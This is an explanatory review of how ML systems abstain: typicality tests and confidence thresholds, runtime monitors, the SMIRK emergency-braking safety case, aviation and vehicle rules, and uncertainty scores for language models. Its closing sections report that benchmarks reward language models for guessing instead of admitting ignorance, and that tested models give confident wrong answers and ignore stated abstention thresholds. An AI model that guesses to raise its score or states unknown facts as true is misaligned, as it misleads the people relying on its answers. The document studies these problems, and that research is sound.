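For new classes, the objection supports using two tests. Accepting an image from a new class is always an error, so a perfect typicality test would leave only mistakes on familiar classes for the confidence threshold to catch. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) had already proposed treating new-class images as failures by definition. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* does this and also counts mistakes on familiar classes, so its metrics address the objection for new classes. They don't cover altered images,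 which a typicality test can reject even when the classifier labels them correctly.

*TrustLoRA* (2025) applies the error-based standard to both kinds of change. The system should reject all images from new classes and the altered images it misclassifies, and accept the altered images it classifies correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends rejecting some altered images as unfamiliar. It argues that alterations range from harmless corruption to damage that makes the task meaningless, and that the system should discard its prediction when the damage is that severe. The paper concedes that there is no agreed boundary between harmless corruption and such damage.

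The error-based standard is also limited in practice, because engineers can count errors only on labelled examples of a fault, and they want a typicality test partly for faults nobody has collected examples of yet. They can still use the standard to measure the test's downside on the alterations they have.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, measured that cost for software that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. An input check rejects images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges. A model check compares the network's internal signals with those from correct detections. The table covers 2,212 ordinary test images. Its first two columns show shares of all images, and the selective risks are calculated from the published figures.

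| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Input check | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model check | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Both | 7.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |

On these images the input check is close to random, since about 21% of the images it rejects are misclassified, compared with 20% of all images. Adding it to the model check lowers coverage from 89% to 73% and selective risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Dario and colleagues conclude that the two checks complement each other because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone, but two monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern.

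On images with the mildest level of random noise, the input check caught every error, but it did so by rejecting almost every image, including nearly all of the 68% that the network classified correctly. The model check caught about one in eight errors. Rejecting almost everything may be the proper response to a failing camera, but it makes the system useless if a little noise is normal. Dario and colleagues accept frequent rejections for rare corruptions, but conclude that their monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

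### Adding typicality without outside images

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, chose their settings without outside data. Their typicality score compares an image with correctly classified training images of the class the network has chosen. This is stricter than the wing's test, which accepts a reading typical of any state. The score uses only the part of the features outside the main directions of variation, because they found that the rest mostly repeats information in the confidence score. They then combine typicality and confidence into one score, with a weight tuned only on familiar images.

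Five ImageNet networks were each tested under 77 conditions, including blur, noise, artistic renderings and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. The combined score ranked correct answers above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone in 379 of the 385 cases, and the losses in the other six were negligible. The gains were also small. For the network with the weakest confidence score, the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers ranked in the right order rose from 83.2% to 84.1%. For one of the strongest, it rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

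Typicality could not replace confidence. On one network, an ordinary nearest-neighbour score ranked correct answers above wrong ones in only 49% of pairs, about the same as guessing. Tuning gave confidence 70% to 95% of the weight in the combined score, which helps explain why adding typicality did so little harm.

These results concern ranking, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen on clean images would keep selective risk low on altered ones. All the images also belonged to classes the networks were trained on. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their score can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class.

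## Emergency braking and the risk of not acting

Rejecting a correct answer only lowers coverage on an image benchmark, but in emergency braking it can leave a car heading for a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe SMIRK, a program that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They published its code, images and safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They warn against installing SMIRK in a real vehicle.

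The stated use is limited to a car driving at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### From the radar to the brakes

Suppose the car is doing 70 km/h and a person is standing in the road.

1. The radar measures the distance to the person and the speed at which it is shrinking. SMIRK divides one by the other to get the time to collision. When this falls below four seconds, which here means at 78 metres, SMIRK checks the latest camera image.
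2. A neural network called YOLOv5 draws boxes around possible pedestrians and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. SMIRK accepts a box if its score is at least 0.448.
3. SMIRK cuts out the contents of the box and passes them to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. This one compresses its input by about 97%. It rebuilds images like those in its training data fairly well and others badly, so SMIRK rejects the image if the mean squared difference between original and copy exceeds 0.004.
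4. A set of simple rules checks that the detection makes physical sense. A pedestrian can't be flying, for example.
5. If the detection passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full power.

Step 2 is the confidence threshold and step 3 is the typicality test. The autoencoder examines only images in which the detector has found a pedestrian, so if the detector misses an unusual-looking person, the typicality test never runs. If step 3 rejects an image, the car doesn't brake, just as if the detector had found no pedestrian. SMIRK has no display or warning sound, so the driver doesn't know that it has abstained.

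The researchers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. It could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but not a cone in the road, which changed too little of the picture. Giving it only the contents of the box solved this problem. The autoencoder still couldn't reliably distinguish shapes from people at close range, so SMIRK skips the typicality test for anything nearer than 10 metres.

### The safety requirements

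Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

The researchers chose the 0.448 threshold to keep false positives at 0.1% of the images held back from training. The only non-pedestrian objects in those images were cylinders, which the network had also seen in training. On new images with cones and spheres, the false-positive rate was 0.42%, more than four times the limit, so the detector needed the typicality test to meet its requirement.

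A separate team of engineers then tested the system on 208,884 images that the developers hadn't used. The images showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a male road worker, cubes and pyramids. The table gives the published percentages, most of which are shares of all images at the given distance, including those without a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and autoencoder |
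|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row exceeds the limit in Borg and colleagues' specification, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences. They conclude that the complete system meets every requirement, but they use a limit of 3% in their results and don't explain the change.

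### What the autoencoder rejected

Within 80 metres, the autoencoder cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. It therefore rejected 2,762 correct detections to remove 307 false ones, so Guérin and colleagues' objection that unfamiliar inputs are not the same as errors applies here.

Nearly all of the 307 false positives were shapes the detector misclassified as people, so removing them reduced the risk of ghost braking. The 23 that remained all involved pedestrians. A detection counts as false if its box overlaps the true box too little, even if it contains a person, in which case braking would be the right response.

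All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 92% of them involved the road worker. The development images showed a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a suit, so the autoencoder may have treated work clothes as unfamiliar. Across all distances, the complete system missed the road worker in 3.8% of images and the woman in 0.1%.

The overall figures understate the problem. The three pedestrians followed the same scripted routes, so each should appear in about a third of the images taken within 50 metres. On that basis, the road worker's miss rate is close to 9%, above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole. Borg and colleagues checked children separately as the most difficult group and found that the results met the limits, but most of the misses for children were beyond 80 metres, outside the required range.

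### The simulated drives

SMIRK did better in complete drives. The researchers chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians to cover every pair of settings for factors such as speed, distance and walking direction. SMIRK started braking in all 25, at the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the car slowed from 11 metres per second to 3.1 before hitting a pedestrian who had been 15 metres away. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. A second of full braking should have slowed the car by several metres per second, so the brakes may have responded late.

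SMIRK did not brake in any of 13 scenarios with shapes. The researchers repeated all 38 scenarios, randomly changing the settings by up to 10%, and SMIRK passed again.

These drives are too few to rule out the problem found in the images. If the autoencoder wrongly rejected 1.8% of pedestrians on the first image, as it did within 80 metres, SMIRK would still have about a 40% chance of braking in all 50 pedestrian drives. The simulator also limits the variety of objects. SMIRK has never been tested on telling a person from a deer or a road sign, and every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature.

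### One bad image can cancel the braking

Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK continues to treat it as rejected regardless of later images. A mistake on a single image can therefore stop SMIRK from braking for a person at all.

An emergency braking system often has time to check more images before it must brake. At 70 km/h, a car that decelerates at 8 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop, plus about 4 metres if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. SMIRK first checks at 78 metres, so it could wait 2.6 seconds and examine about 26 more images before it had to brake.

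The strict policy does protect against ghost braking. Suppose a cone has a 1% chance of passing the autoencoder on each image. If the images were independent and SMIRK braked as soon as one passed, the cone would trigger the brakes in 23% of encounters. Successive images are usually similar, so the real figure would probably be lower. A compromise would be to brake when, say, three of the last five images pass. That would delay braking by a few tenths of a second but protect against both kinds of single-image mistake.

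### Comparing the harm of each choice

Let p be the probability that the object is a pedestrian, M the harm of not braking for a pedestrian, and G the harm of braking for something else. If braking for a real pedestrian counts as harmless, the expected harm of each choice is

$$
\begin{aligned}
H_{\text{act}}&=(1-p)\,G,\\
H_{\text{abstain}}&=p\,M,\\
H_{\text{fallback}}&=C+p\,m\,M+(1-p)\,g\,G .
\end{aligned}
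$$

Here "abstain" means that nobody brakes. The fallback fails to brake for a share m of pedestrians and brakes needlessly for a share g of other objects. C is any harm from the handover itself, such as startling the driver.

If missing a pedestrian is ten times as harmful as ghost braking, braking is better than doing nothing whenever p, the probability that a pedestrian is present, is above 1/11, or about 9%. A more reliable driver raises this threshold, so SMIRK should leave more cases to them. If the driver never brakes needlessly, the threshold is 33% when they brake for 80% of the pedestrians that SMIRK leaves to them, and 67% when they brake for 95%.

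Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection. For an emergency brake, rejecting a cone does no harm, but rejecting a person may be fatal, so the penalty depends on the object's class, which the classifier is unsure about.

To see how this affects the typicality test, suppose the detector reports 10,000 pedestrians, of which 9,000 are real and 1,000 are other objects. Suppose also that a missed pedestrian counts as 10 units of harm and a ghost braking as 1.

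| | No typicality test | Moderate test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians rejected | 0 | 45 | 270 |
| Other objects accepted | 1,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Coverage | 100% | 91.6% | 87.4% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Total harm if nobody brakes after a rejection | 1,000 | 650 | 2,710 |
| Total harm if the driver brakes for 80% | 1,000 | 290 | 550 |
| Total harm if the driver brakes for 95% | 1,000 | 223 | 145 |

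Coverage here is the share of reported pedestrians, including objects that are not people, for which the car brakes. The strict test has by far the lowest selective risk, but without a fallback it does the most harm, nearly three times as much as no typicality test. It is the best choice only with the more reliable driver. A designer who set the limit by selective risk would miss this harm, because selective risk doesn't count the people for whom the system failed to brake.

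SMIRK's results allow a similar comparison. Within 80 metres, the autoencoder caused the system to miss the pedestrian in an additional 1.8% of images that contained one, and it removed false positives in about 5% of images without a pedestrian. If leaving a pedestrian to the driver is ten times as harmful as ghost braking, the autoencoder reduces total harm only where other objects outnumber pedestrians by more than about 3.5 to one. Pedestrians appeared in 96% of the test images within that range. On a real road, a radar might well detect far more boxes and cones than people, and the autoencoder could then do more good than harm. This comparison is rough because it treats each image as a separate decision.

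### Leaving the decision to the driver

SMIRK relies on the driver whenever it abstains. That is reasonable if the driver is watching the road, but emergency braking is most useful when the driver hasn't seen the pedestrian. The share m should therefore be estimated from cases where the driver has not yet reacted, and it will be higher there than in ordinary driving. Poor visibility could raise it further, because fog can both hide a pedestrian from the driver and make an image unlike those the autoencoder was trained on.

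A warning would make this fallback more useful. A driver travelling at 70 km/h who was warned 78 metres from a stationary person and took 1.5 seconds to react would travel 29 metres before braking and could still stop about 25 metres short of the person. If a pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead, the warning would come too late. Drivers might also learn to ignore the warnings if many were false.

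### Choosing a default manoeuvre

The system could also take a cautious action when a test fails. For example, SMIRK could brake gently when the detector reports a pedestrian but the autoencoder rejects the image. At 4 m/s², half the deceleration assumed for full braking, a car travelling at 70 km/h stops in about 47 metres. If it began braking 78 metres from the pedestrian, it would stop well short, and a driver behind would have more time to react than in a full emergency stop. SMIRK could brake harder if the autoencoder accepted later images.

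The cautious manoeuvre depends on the situation. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) studies a neural network that uses wing-mounted cameras to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centre line. If the network fails, one fallback is to stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. Stopping is a sensible default on the ground, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

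Their monitor also evaluates behaviour over time. It ignores brief errors, which the steering controller can correct, and raises an alarm when a large heading error lasts about ten seconds. When it detects a serious violation, a switch replaces the network with a fallback component.

The designer still has to decide what counts as a violation. He and colleagues varied the aircraft's starting position and heading in simulation, and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centre line. Almost no runs succeeded with a 30-foot limit, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50 feet. With a strict limit, the system would constantly use its fallback, but loosening the limit too far could let the aircraft leave the runway.

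### Switching to a simpler controller

The simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simpler one that engineers trust. The complex controller normally runs the system, but a monitor hands control to the simpler one before the system reaches a state where the simpler one could no longer keep it safe. The wing researchers suggested a similar use for their stall monitor.

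For a car approaching a stationary object, the simpler controller could be a radar-only brake. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes respond and a the rate of braking, the handover must happen while

$$\text{distance}\ge vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 70 km/h, with the earlier figures, this comes to about 28 metres. The camera system could examine images from 78 metres down to that point and brake early if it recognized a pedestrian. If the object was still in the way at 28 metres, the radar brake would take over, so the car would still brake after a rejected image.

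The safety argument then depends mainly on the radar, the brakes and the handover rule, and much less on the neural network. It also depends on the assumptions behind the formula. The required distance is longer on a wet road, and a person who steps out 15 metres ahead is already too close. Simplex works best when the trusted controller's own actions do little harm, but the radar brake would also stop for cones and empty boxes, which is the ghost braking that SMIRK's camera is meant to prevent.

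The simpler controller must also avoid relying on whatever has failed. He and colleagues simulated dirt or an insect on the camera lens, which could also make a second program using the same camera fail. One fallback they suggest is dead reckoning, which estimates the aircraft's position from its last known position and its movement since then. It can work without the camera, but its errors build up, so it is suitable only for a short time.

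### What the rules ask for in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects AI developers to define operating conditions and monitor performance. Under international road-vehicle standards, manufacturers should show that remaining risks are acceptable. No requirement for both a typicality test and a confidence threshold appears in EASA's summaries of its proposals, in Borg and colleagues' account of ISO 21448, or in the published scope of ISO/PAS 8800.

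EASA's main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper from March 2024. EASA calls the paper's objectives usable but not definitive, though it may apply them to individual certification projects. Applicants must define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. A company that wants to use an approved model at a different airport, for instance, should check how those conditions change.

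*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) goes further. Its summary of certification guidance lists two mandatory measures: supervising environmental conditions during operation and checking that they match the training data. This is close to a typicality test but can give different results. A monitor that checks weather, light and speed would accept a clear afternoon on a country road, even if the camera showed a pyramid or an unfamiliar road worker. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report on neural networks in aviation, covers out-of-distribution inputs and uncertainty estimation in separate sections.

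EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation in which a person may be absent, and invited comments until 12 August.

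In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including how a company will detect declining performance, changes in data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. SMIRK's silent handover to the driver would be hard to defend on this point.

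ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a working detector that mistakes a cone for a person. Borg and colleagues used a draft of the standard, which ISO has since published. They describe a cycle in which engineers analyse risks, change the design, test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard leaves the choice of evidence to the manufacturer. SMIRK has an autoencoder because its developers decided the system must reject objects unlike its training data.

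ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes safety-related properties that manufacturers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk, without detailing particular AI methods. ISO's August 2024 draft includes sections on metrics and threshold design and on examples of architectural measures. All About Industries' *Creating Trust in AI-Driven Vehicles* lists safeguards during operation among the kinds of evidence ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to an object detector, the type of component SMIRK uses to find pedestrians, but leaves out some requirements.

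## Language models that check both the question and the answer

Both tests have counterparts for language models, even though a language model can produce more texts than anyone could list and a braking system chooses between only two actions. The typicality test checks whether the question or document resembles the model's training text, and the confidence test checks whether the model's output is likely to be right.

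### Summaries of unfamiliar articles

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tried both tests on two models that are now several generations old. One wrote one-sentence summaries and the other translated English into French. They had fine-tuned the summarizer on BBC news articles. When they gave it CNN articles, it sometimes produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

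A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The obvious confidence score is perplexity, which is low when the tokens' probabilities are high:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\Big).$$

Here x is the article and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the summary. Ren and colleagues found that perplexity often fails to identify an unfamiliar article. It was higher for a CNN or Daily Mail article than for a BBC one in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

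The fault resembles the one in Bayes' rule at x = -10. At each step the model divides a total probability of 100% among the possible next tokens, however strange the article is. Once a summary begins with a stock phrase, the remaining tokens can all have high probabilities whatever the article is about.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues measured familiarity inside the network instead. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and averaging these lists over an article gives a single point z. The researchers fitted one multidimensional bell curve to the points for 10,000 BBC articles and another to those for 10,000 general web pages. They then took the squared Mahalanobis distance, the measure the wing researchers used for several sensors, from z to each curve and subtracted one from the other:

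$$\text{RMD}(z)=(z-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-(z-\mu_0)^{T}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

The first term uses the mean and covariance of the BBC articles, and the second uses those of the web pages. A negative result means the article looks more like BBC news than like the web in general.

Suppose one article has squared distances of 900 from the BBC articles and 950 from the web pages, and another has 800 and 700. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives relative distances of -50 and +100, so the second article counts as less familiar even though it is closer to the BBC articles. The subtraction cancels the effect of features that make a text far from both collections. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the subtraction raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 65% to 83%.

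The same calculation works on the summary. The table shows how often each score ranked a text as stranger than a BBC article, along with the average rating people gave the model's summaries.

| Source | Perplexity | Relative distance of the summary | Human rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | | | 3.5 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 42% | 96% | 3.1 |
| Stories from Reddit | 91% | 99.8% | 2.3 |
| Chat conversations | 85% | 99.8% | 1.9 |

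### Output quality at each abstention rate

Ren and colleagues combined the scores by ranking all the texts by perplexity and by relative distance, adding the two percentile ranks, and abstaining on the texts with the highest totals. This method limits the sum of the two ranks rather than each score separately.

With equal numbers of texts from the four sources and no abstention, the average rating is 2.7. A system that dropped whole sources, worst first, would reach 3.0 at 25% abstention, 3.3 at 50% and 3.5 at 75%. The combined score removed texts in much the same order, starting with chats and Reddit stories, and removed no news articles until it was abstaining on more than 30% of texts. Averaged over abstention rates, quality was about 4% higher than with perplexity alone, but only about 1% higher than with relative distance alone.

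Most of the benefit came from telling the sources apart. Among BBC articles, relative distance had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement), while perplexity had a correlation of 0.26. Among the chats, relative distance was useful, but perplexity's correlation fell to 0.07.

In translation, relative distance was better than perplexity only at abstention rates above 65%. The combined score again did best, improving average quality over perplexity by about 3%. Legal texts came from outside the training data, but neither score marked them as unfamiliar. This did no harm, because the model translated legal texts better than any others, including new texts from its own training source. Accepting them was correct by the standard of Guérin and colleagues, who judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

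### Ambiguous comments and unfamiliar ones

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, studied tasks such as finding toxic comments. People often disagree about what counts as toxic, so many errors occur on comments that look entirely ordinary. The researchers' rule uses a distance or density score d for unfamiliar texts and a probability-based score u, one minus the top class probability, for ambiguous ones. It replaces both scores with ranks, written R, and gives each text a total doubt of

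$$
U=\begin{cases}
R_{\text{familiar}}(u) & \text{if } d\le\delta_1 \text{ and } u\le\delta_2,\\
R_{\text{all}}(u) & \text{if } d\le\delta_1 \text{ and } u>\delta_2,\\
(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{all}}(d)+\alpha\,R_{\text{all}}(u) & \text{if } d>\delta_1 .
\end{cases}
$$

The rule ranks a familiar, clear text only against other familiar texts, which keeps its uncertainty score low. A familiar but ambiguous text gets its full ambiguity rank. For a less familiar text, the rule combines the ranks for unfamiliarity and ambiguity, because the classifier's probabilities are still somewhat informative. In the settings the researchers tried, at most a fifth of the training texts count as familiar, so for most texts the rule is a weighted sum of the two ranks.

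They tested the rule on eight tasks with two small language models, ELECTRA and BERT. The table gives the sum of losses over all levels of coverage for five of the tasks, using ELECTRA and Mahalanobis distance. Lower is better, and the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Probability alone | Distance alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ParaDetox) | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
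| Machine-written hate speech (ToxiGen) | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Newsgroup topics | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| Implicit hate speech | 380 | 386 | 386 |
| Amazon review ratings | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

The combined rule did better than either of its components alone on six of the eight tasks with each model. Several of these improvements, including the one on ParaDetox, are smaller than the variation between training runs, but the 12% reduction on newsgroup topics is substantial. The rule adds less than 5% to the running time, whereas an ensemble, which runs several copies of the model and compares their answers, adds 400%.

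Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the rule helped least where the test texts differed most from the training texts. They suggest that most errors there come from unfamiliar texts, which the distance score already handles. Their Amazon results don't fit that explanation, because the reviews showed the largest shift and yet the distance score did far worse than probability.

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) later extended this research to medicine, studying when a system should abstain from predicting a patient's death or assigning diagnosis codes from medical records.

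### Where the analogy weakens

The BBC summarizer was trained on a well-defined kind of text. A general model learns from a large share of the public web, so almost any input resembles something in its training data. Relative Mahalanobis distance cannot separate typical from atypical inputs if the training text and the background text are the same collection, because the two terms in the formula are then equal and every input scores zero. A company can still measure how far a question lies from, say, its past customer enquiries. But that boundary marks the company's intended use, and the model may give good answers outside it and bad answers within it.

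Density scores have also performed worse on text generation than on classification. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes their reported results on generation as notably low and proposes calculating them token by token instead.

The confidence test can reject an answer the model is confident in, because one answer can have many wordings. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 40%, "It's Canberra" 30%, "The capital is Canberra" 20% and "Sydney" 10%. The model is 90% confident that the answer is Canberra, but a test that requires 50% for the most probable wording would reject it. Semantic entropy addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how evenly they spread over the groups.

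Grouping doesn't always help. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested several scores on Qwen3-14B, an open model. On trivia questions, semantic entropy scored 0.64 at predicting errors and the plain probability of the answer scored 0.74, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Trivia answers are short, which leaves few wordings to merge. Combining all the scores gave 0.787 on these questions but only 0.555 on a collection that includes ambiguous questions. Adding an estimate of each question's ambiguity raised these figures only to 0.813 and 0.562.

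A model can also lack the answer to a familiar kind of question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. People often ask for birthdays, so no typicality test on the wording would have rejected the question. The disagreement between the three answers was a much better sign that the model did not know the date.

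Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on such errors for facts that follow no pattern. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data leave out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model (one trained only to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The limit assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated. A model can make fewer errors by abstaining, so the result doesn't show that all language models must make things up.

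*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defined truth only by the source of the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it states something that Wikipedia lacks, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid and erroneous ones.

### Why scoring can reward guessing

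Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing never scores worse. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong, and only the tenth could give any credit for "I don't know".

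They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the answer is right with probability p, answering pays when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>t .$$

The exam instructions state Chow's confidence threshold explicitly. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of nine. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of two, but its formula gives three. With a penalty of two, guessing would raise the expected score whenever confidence is above 67%.

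Earlier tests also penalized errors, but most didn't tell the model by how much. The larger the hidden penalty, the more a test favors models that decline to answer when unsure, so developers have no agreed target. If the question states the confidence threshold for answering, one model can score best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for software repairs, to adopt this change, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

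They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in each use, which a general benchmark can't account for. Their scheme also treats a biography with one wrong date as the same error as one that is entirely invented.

### How leading models abstain now

The testing company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark partly in response to this argument. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without searching the web. The instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't state a penalty or a threshold.

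A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}} .$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it differs from both selective risk and the share of all responses that are wrong. Three invented models, each asked 1,000 questions and giving no partial answers, show the difference. The first scores roughly the same as a leading model.

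| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, often guesses | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 91% | 13% |
| Knows less, seldom guesses | 500 | 20 | 480 | 4% | 52% | 4% |
| Knows very little, seldom answers | 20 | 10 | 970 | 1% | 3% | 33% |

The third model has the lowest hallucination rate and the highest selective risk. Something similar may happen in practice, since a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%) in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis.

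In October 2026 the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort with the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of Claude's responses were wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

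Claude Fable 5.2 guessed about as often at the two lower effort settings that Artificial Analysis lists among the leaders. Its accuracy was 78% and 77% and its net scores were 65 and 64, so about 13% of its responses were wrong at each setting.

Models have improved greatly on the benchmark since its launch. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and answered 36% of questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 81%.

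The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The first invented model scores 670 points and the second scores 480. With a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, the first would score -290 and the second 320. The first model might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated that penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold.

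"Hallucination rate" also has no standard meaning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%. Readers can't compare these figures with those from AA-Omniscience without knowing which responses each figure covers.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues published a new version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026. This version gives one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and t for an abstention, so answering is worthwhile in the same cases as in the earlier version. The accompanying notes, *Reproducing the experiments*, describe a test of four frontier models on 4,326 factual questions with different instructions about abstaining.

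The result only partly supports the proposal. Moon (2026) found in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored lower than a program that abstained on every question.

Moon then examined whether smaller open models respond to the threshold or only to the invitation to abstain. The main experiments used twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should have raised it.

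Without the extra line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. On 40% of the questions, one version made decisions that were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right. For example, it would decline a question at a low threshold but answer it at a higher one.

A model might ignore the threshold because it can't judge its own answers, so Moon gave the models a candidate answer, a stated probability that it was correct, and the threshold. If the probability was 70%, for example, they should have given the answer at a threshold of 50% and withheld it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. An inability to judge their own answers therefore can't be the whole explanation. Moon's results may not carry over to the largest models, whose responses at least changed in the right direction in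 the *Nature* experiment.

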